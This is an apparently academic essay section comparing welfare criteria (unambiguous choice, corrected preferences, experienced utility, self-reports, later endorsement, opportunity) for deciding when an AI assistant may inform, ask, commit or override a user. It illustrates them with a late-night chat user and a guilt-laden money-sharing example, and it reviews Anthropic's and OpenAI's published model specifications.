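In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to permit some influence on people's preferences, but not all. They regard changes in preferences as normal and unavoidable, and object that a rule which always allows doing nothing will often recommend doing nothing. In their framework, a system tries to improve a person's well-being within several limits.

One limit, which they call reflective endorsement, restricts how dissatisfied the person would be looking back from her final state, measured by how strongly she would then prefer another course that had been readily available. The late chats pass easily, since the changed user prefers them to quiet weeks. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine this limit with others. Bounded influence restricts how far her preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline such as minimal intervention.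 In the example, her valuation of a late week moved from −4 to 6, so a limit of 5 points would rule out the chats. Another limit requires that factual errors affecting her preferences do not grow. It would exclude an assistant that won her over by telling her that four hours of sleep are enough, but would allow one that strengthened her taste for company at midnight without leaving her with false beliefs.

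The framework is theoretical, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences, how large the limits should be and which baseline to use. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's existing preferences reflect an addiction, because helping may then require a large change. They allow the baseline to vary with the setting, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor, who also changes what students care about. The choir would break the same 5-point limit as the late chats. A developer who wanted to allow the choir and forbid the chats could give them different baselines, but would first have to decide that joining a choir is more like taking a lesson than like chatting late at night.

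## Which welfare standard an AI could defend

A developer who wants to permit the choir and forbid the late chats needs a welfare criterion, a rule for what counts as evidence that a person is better off. The main candidates are unambiguous choice, corrected preference, total experienced utility, self-reported well-being and later endorsement. They differ in whether behavior alone is enough to apply them, whose judgment comes first, and what they would allow an AI system to do.

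*Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) helps explain why the candidates conflict. It describes two principles that standard economics accepts together. Normative context-independence holds that what is good for a person does not depend on how her options are framed, and consumer sovereignty holds that whatever she chooses in a context is best for her in that context. Both principles would give the same ranking if framing never affected choices.

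Suppose that in the afternoon the late-night user would choose to go to bed at eleven, but at eleven she would choose to keep typing. If consumer sovereignty holds, going to bed at eleven is better for her in the afternoon and worse for her at eleven. If her welfare stays the same all day, one of those choices is mistaken. An economist has to give up either consumer sovereignty or the principle that her welfare stays the same, and the user's choices do not show which. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also stress that the analyst chooses which features matter to a person's welfare, and that the person might reject that list.

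### Five criteria and what they permit

Unambiguous choice is the only standard that can rest on behavior alone, and even then someone must first decide what counts as a frame and which choices rest on a misunderstanding. The standard puts the user's own judgment first and lets an assistant act for her only where her choices agree across frames. It gives the assistant no guidance in many of the cases where she most needs help, but it can still rule out some actions. For example, if she would refuse in every frame to let the assistant email her employer at midnight, the assistant should not do it.

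Corrected preferences are what people would choose if they were informed, attentive and self-controlled. The judgment is nominally the user's, but whoever defines the corrections strongly influences it, because the user's behavior does not show which choices need correcting. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences themselves cannot determine what would count as full information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that better information does not help when someone's values change for reasons other than learning, as when she takes up a new way of life.

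This criterion could allow an assistant to override almost any choice its developers consider a mistake. It is easiest to defend for factual errors, because the assistant can test the correction by telling the user the fact. If she has misread the clock, the assistant can tell her the time and see whether she stops what she is doing.

Total experienced utility puts how each moment feels above the person's own judgment of her life. Clicks do not reveal those feelings, so a system would need frequent reports or physiological measurements. With good measurements, the criterion would permit an assistant to lock the user's laptop at eleven against her will, or to tell her a comforting lie she would never uncover. Kahneman and colleagues avoid such conclusions by using the measure only where it is relevant according to a separate value judgment. A hospital could use it to choose between two equally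 effective treatments without using it to decide what patients should do with their lives.

Self-reports put the person's judgment first, but the question influences how she forms it. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, imagine a man, Norman, who feels only hunger and fatigue. Suppose he scores 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue, where higher is better. His overall score is 4.5 with equal weights, 4 with twice the weight on hunger, and 5 with twice the weight on fatigue. If he reports a happiness of 4 and a satisfaction of 5, the two words may have led him to use different weights. A system that aimed to raise his answers could do so by changing the wording or asking at a better moment. Developers can reduce this risk by training the system on something else and using self-reports to check it.

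Later endorsement judges an assistant's influence on a person by whether she will approve of it afterward. The assistant cannot observe her future approval when it acts, so it must predict it. The criterion would permit influence that wins her approval by changing her standards, unless developers add limits on deception and on how far her preferences may move. But it also allows for growth, which a rule based on her present choices might prevent. For example, the shy singer could later be grateful to have joined a choir that she would at first have refused to join.

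### Norma divides the money

These criteria mostly treat choosing as a way to get an outcome. Bernheim and colleagues point out that choosing is also an experience, which may bring guilt, pride or anxiety. Someone may therefore pick one option for herself when a different one would be best for her if another party decided.

Their example, adapted from Kőszegi and Rabin, concerns Norma, who must divide some money with a friend. Suppose she can keep $4 or give each of them $2. She would love to have all the money, but she would feel guilty about taking it when she could have shared. Her welfare is

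U(X, x) = u(x) − [highest v in X − v(x)]

Here X is the set of options she had, x is the outcome, u(x) is how much she likes the outcome itself, and v(x) is how virtuous it is. The part in brackets is her guilt, which is zero if she picks the most virtuous option or had only one option. In the table, u equals the dollars she receives, and v is 5 for sharing and 0 for keeping everything.

| Who decides | Outcome for Norma | Her welfare |
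|---|---|---|
| Norma | $2 | 2 − (5 − 5) = 2 |
| Norma | $4 | 4 − (5 − 0) = −1 |
| Someone else | $2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Someone else | $4 | 4 − 0 = 4 |

Norma shares the money whenever the choice is hers, so the unambiguous choice relation ranks sharing above keeping everything. Yet she would be better off if someone else gave her all of it.

A second woman might feel no guilt and simply like sharing, with a welfare of 5 from the even split and 2 from having everything. Like Norma, she prefers to share by three points. A Bradley–Terry model would predict that each woman shares about 95% of the time, and observing more of their choices would not help distinguish them. But if an assistant divided the money, Norma would be better off with $4 and the other woman with $2.

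Letting Norma hand over the decision does not help either. If she could choose between dividing the money herself and letting a computer give her everything, she would feel responsible for picking the computer, so she would divide the money herself. Bernheim and colleagues see little psychological basis for assuming that only the final choice causes guilt. They prove that, without some such assumption, adding more stages of choice can never reveal how much Norma likes the outcomes themselves.

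Anxiety can cause the same problem. A worker who thinks carefully about retirement may worry about poverty and save a great deal to calm herself. She might prefer a more modest pension arranged by someone else, if it let her stop thinking about retirement. No informed choice can reveal this preference, because making one requires her to think about retirement, and a criterion based on informed preferences would miss it too.

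### Combining choices with reports

Bernheim and colleagues propose a method that uses both kinds of evidence:

1. People report how each option makes them feel, for example how guilty or how financially satisfied.
2. Their choices show how much weight they give to each feeling.
3. The analyst applies those weights to the feelings people report when someone else decides.

Suppose Norma's choices imply a weight of 3 on financial satisfaction and −4 on guilt, with both feelings on a scale from 0 to 1. If she shares, her satisfaction is 0.5 and her guilt is 0, for a score of 1.5. If she takes everything, her satisfaction is 1 and her guilt is 0.6, for a score of 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, so she shares. If a computer gives her everything, her guilt might be only 0.1, which would raise the score to 2.6.

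They tested the method online with 2,740 people. Participants chose between a fairer division of money that gave their partner something and one that gave them more and their partner nothing. The share who chose the fairer division ranged from 32%, when it cost them $2 and gave the partner 50 cents, to 83%, when it cost 50 cents and gave the partner $2. In other rounds, a computer assigned the amounts. People reported seven feelings, including guilt, pride, happiness and overall satisfaction.

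In the main version, people got more welfare from a division when the computer had assigned it, and the difference was larger for unfair divisions. Choices therefore overstated how much people would gain from being assigned a fair division. In some cases, an analyst using only choices would conclude that people would rather receive the fair division when they would in fact rather receive the unfair one. Reports of happiness and satisfaction were not enough either, because they gave less weight to guilt and unfairness than people's choices did.

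The stakes were only a few dollars, and the participants had to predict some of their feelings. The method also assumes that people care only about their own mental states. If Norma wants her friend to have the money even if she never learns what happened to it, the method cannot count that wish.

An AI system that acts on a user's behalf faces Norma's problem. If a developer trained it on how she divides bills, answers invitations or shares out chores, it would learn what she does when she bears the responsibility. It could then copy a sacrifice she makes only to avoid guilt. Asking her each time would give her back the responsibility she wanted to give up.

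But this does not mean that the assistant should take everything for her. The friend's interests matter too, and she may feel responsible for what her assistant does. When a version of the experiment showed people which division the computer had passed over, they got the same welfare from the unfair division whether they or the computer had chosen it. An honest assistant that told Norma what it had declined on her behalf might therefore remove much of the benefit. The experiment gives a good reason not to infer her welfare directly from her choices, but a much weaker reason for an assistant to be selfish on her behalf without telling her.

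### Preferences as evidence

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, because people prefer some things for other people's sake and others because they are mistaken. He treats preferences as evidence of welfare, and as good evidence only when people are pursuing their own interests and know enough to judge them well.

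On this view, the student's choice of a practical career for her parents' sake is only weak evidence about her own welfare. Before relying on a choice, a developer could ask whether the user was choosing for herself and whether she knew how tired she would be.

A critic can reply that nobody can tell whether someone is a good judge of her own welfare without first knowing what welfare is. Hausman thinks that everyday knowledge is enough. A court can check whether a witness had a clear view of an accident without knowing who caused it, and a developer can check whether a user knew the time without a theory of the good life. This answer is convincing when the user lacks facts, but less convincing when she knows them and the dispute is about how much weight to give tonight relative to tomorrow.

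Hausman's view also supports fewer conclusions than it may seem to. If the late-night user misjudges how tired she will be, her decision to keep typing is poor evidence that staying up is good for her, but that does not make it evidence that going to bed would be better.

### Protecting opportunity

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Robert Sugden proposes opportunity as the criterion and would not measure welfare at all. He argues that economists should address people themselves instead of advising an imaginary planner who wants to make them better off. People, he argues, have an interest in being able to get whatever they may turn out to want. This criterion does not require their preferences to be consistent. Someone who wants to sleep in the afternoon and to talk at midnight can regard both decisions as her own.

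An AI system that followed this criterion would have no permission to override her. It would keep her options open and make it easy for her to leave.

The phone experiment, in which participants paid to have fewer options, is less of a problem for Sugden than it seems, because a limit that people can buy is itself an option. He can therefore welcome products that offer one. Norma is a harder case for him because she would benefit from losing an option but cannot bring herself to ask for its removal.

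Sugden's criterion also seems too permissive toward an assistant that keeps the user typing by ending every reply with a question. She can close the laptop at any time, so by this criterion the assistant has taken nothing away from her. A defender could say that her opportunities depend partly on what she notices, and object to designs that make stopping hard to think of. But that would bring back some of the judgments about attention and self-control that Sugden hoped to avoid.

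### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems aim for standards that fit their roles instead of for people's preferences. They think a learned reward is adequate for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against comfort, but not for an assistant that helps with many parts of someone's life over months or years. They think that assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant.

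On their account, a good assistant does not assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, the assistant helps the person decide and stays neutral about which option is best. It respects her values, lets them change without manipulating them, and considers other people's interests.

They argue that developers already do something similar. Annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than say what they would want for themselves. Their comparisons teach a model an approximate standard for replies, even though developers call this learning human preferences.

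People can dispute what makes a good assistant, and a gambling company and a doctor would describe one differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards, and that people who disagree about how to live may still agree on how an assistant should behave. That is plausible, since patients of many faiths can agree that a nurse should not lie to them. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that an assistant might dissuade an angry person from acting against their "better nature". To recognize someone's better nature, the assistant needs a view about which of their wishes matter most, so even an assistant with an agreed role has to judge what is good for the person.

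### Values that people can articulate

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record what people care about in a more structured form than rankings or free text. They argue that a preference ranking doesn't show whether a preference reflects an impulse, an addiction, social pressure or a considered value. Their models would restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to say what they like.

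In one method, a language model interviews people about a difficult choice and asks what they would pay attention to when making it. One question was how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If asked for their preferences or principles, people might just vote for an outcome or give a slogan. When asked what they would pay attention to, they describe features such as whether a reply is kind or supportive. The method counts these features as values only if people care about them not only as a means to something else.

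The late-night user might say that on a good evening she pays attention to whether she feels understood and whether she will have patience with her children in the morning. When two values conflict, Edelman and colleagues suggest looking for a broader one that explains when each should come first. For example, honesty and tact might both be part of respecting the other person. The user's two values might both be part of caring for herself and her family, which could favor company on a lonely Friday and sleep before a school day.

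A skeptic may doubt that the grammar is neutral, because a rule that excludes "acquiring wealth" as only a means to other ends will misdescribe someone who values wealth for its own sake. Edelman and colleagues can reply that any useful record of values must leave something out, and that an open rule is easier to challenge than the hidden assumptions in a click model. But they acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. These models would also have to outperform the values questionnaire that Yao and colleagues tested, which was barely better than guessing.

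### Nine views of one evening

The table applies each approach to the late-night user.

| Approach | Whose judgment comes first | Was staying up good for her? | What the assistant may do at eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous choice | Hers, where her choices agree | Unranked if she chooses differently in the afternoon | Ask her, or keep her existing settings |
| Corrected preference | Hers, after corrections that others define | No, if weakness of will kept her up | Correct factual errors, and possibly end the chat |
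| Total experienced utility | Her feelings, under an analyst's rule for adding them | No, if she gains 6 points and loses 8 the next day | Whatever raises the total |
| Self-reported well-being | Hers, in answer to someone else's question | Depends on the wording and the day | Whatever raises her answers |
| Later endorsement | Her later self's | No after one week, but perhaps yes after a month of late chats | Whatever she will approve of |
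| Hausman's evidential view | Hers, if she is well informed and choosing for herself | Probably, if she knew how tired she would be | Give her the facts |
| Sugden's opportunity criterion | Hers at each moment | He would not try to say | Make it easy to stop or continue |
| A good assistant | The standards that people agree on for the role | The assistant should not claim to know | Help her decide without steering her |
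| Thick models of value | Hers, as values she can explain | Depends on what she values about the evening | Remind her of those values |

Most of these approaches would allow the assistant to tell her the time, but they differ far more on whether it may stop her. A developer can therefore choose a cautious action before deciding what welfare is, as long as actions that interfere more require more evidence.

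### Informing, asking, committing and overriding

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Telling the user that it is one o'clock is barely paternalistic, whereas ending the conversation against her will clearly is. In between, an assistant can ask whether she wants to stop, or offer a commitment device, which is a way for her to restrict her own later choices.

In two earlier accounts of her, she gains 3.7 points by staying up if she loves chatting and chooses well, and loses 3.2 points if she is weak-willed. The table shows how likely weakness of will must be before each action does more good than harm on average. It uses those figures and invented estimates of how people respond.

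| Action | Weak-willed users who stop | Contented users who stop | Other cost | Required probability of weak will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her the time | 20% | 2% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Ask whether she wants to stop | 30% | 5% | 0.1 | 25% |
| Apply a two-minute wait that she agreed to | 60% | 20% | 0.2 | 35% |
| End the conversation | 100% | 100% | 2 | 83% |

For the last row, let p be the probability that she is weak-willed. Ending the conversation does more good than harm if 3.2p − 3.7(1 − p) − 2 is above zero, which requires p to exceed 5.7/6.9, or 83%. The 2 is subtracted for her frustration and loss of control. Without it, the threshold would fall to 54%. How much to subtract is a value judgment, so people who place a high value on freedom will require a higher p.

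An AI cannot estimate p from the chat log, because both accounts predict that the user would type the same messages. It needs evidence from elsewhere, of a different kind for each action.

To inform the user, the assistant needs a true and relevant fact. It should still be selective, because hearing about her pension or her sleep every evening may make her anxious.

A developer should ask a question only with some reason to think the answer will change what the assistant does. The wording may also affect the answer, as with "Shall we stop here?" and "Would you like one more idea?" Because a question also makes the person asked responsible for the answer, an assistant should sometimes offer to handle a whole class of minor decisions without asking.

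Before setting up a commitment device, an AI needs evidence that the user wants it when she is thinking about her evenings as a whole. She also needs a way to revise it. In the phone experiment, most people who could set limits did so, but many participants had not wanted to change their phone use. That supports offering everyone limits without imposing them.

Overriding someone's choice requires strong evidence about that particular person and a harm large enough to justify the interference. Pulling a tourist out of the path of a bus meets both conditions, since the tourist almost certainly does not want to be hit and there is no time to explain. An assistant that ends a chat because the user may be tired is acting on weak evidence to prevent a minor harm.

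### What the laboratories have written down

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. For example, if Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix some code, it can voice its concerns but should make the fix the user's way.

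In the document, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, with people returning because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

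"Would endorse on reflection" is closest to corrected preference, because it concerns what someone would approve of after thinking it over, even if they never do. The hope that people will leave conversations feeling better off points instead to self-reported well-being. Anthropic also tells Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, which treats flattery and isolation as harmful and moralizing as disrespectful. This resembles the ideal of a good assistant and gives the model some guidance when a user's preferences are unclear.

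The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on autonomy (OpenAI, 2025). It describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people, and aims to maximize users' freedom to use the assistant as they need, so far as this is safe and feasible. Each instruction has a level of authority, and to avoid paternalism OpenAI prefers to place as many as possible at the lowest level, where a user's request or even the context can override them. OpenAI also tells the model to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This approach is close to consumer sovereignty, with some of Sugden's concern for keeping options open.

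Users cannot remove some of the limits on an assistant. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that the October version added a section called "Respect real-world ties" at the highest level of authority. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. A user who asked for a companion that talks this way would not get one, so here OpenAI puts a standard for the assistant's role above the user's present choice. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle relationships with teenagers.

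In March 2026, OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". Such phrases may keep the late-night user typing, and removing them still leaves her free to continue. A developer needs much less evidence to justify removing them than to justify ending the conversation.

Edelman and colleagues doubt that documents of this kind can guide a model reliably, because plain text does not define how its principles fit together. A model told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The phrases "long-term flourishing" and "without being paternalistic" are similarly open to interpretation. Anthropic thinks explaining its reasons makes good values more likely to develop in training, but acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always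 match the document. OpenAI likewise says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

Publishing the standards does let outsiders dispute them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. For the late-night user, the most important thing to question may be how the model predicts what she would endorse on reflection, since it has to do this while she types and cannot observe her reflecting. A developer could record these predictions and compare them with what a sample of users say, on a quiet afternoon, about which kinds of reliance they want. The comparison would show how well the model predicts people's afternoon judgments, but someone would still have to decide whether those judgments should count for more than those they make at midnight.
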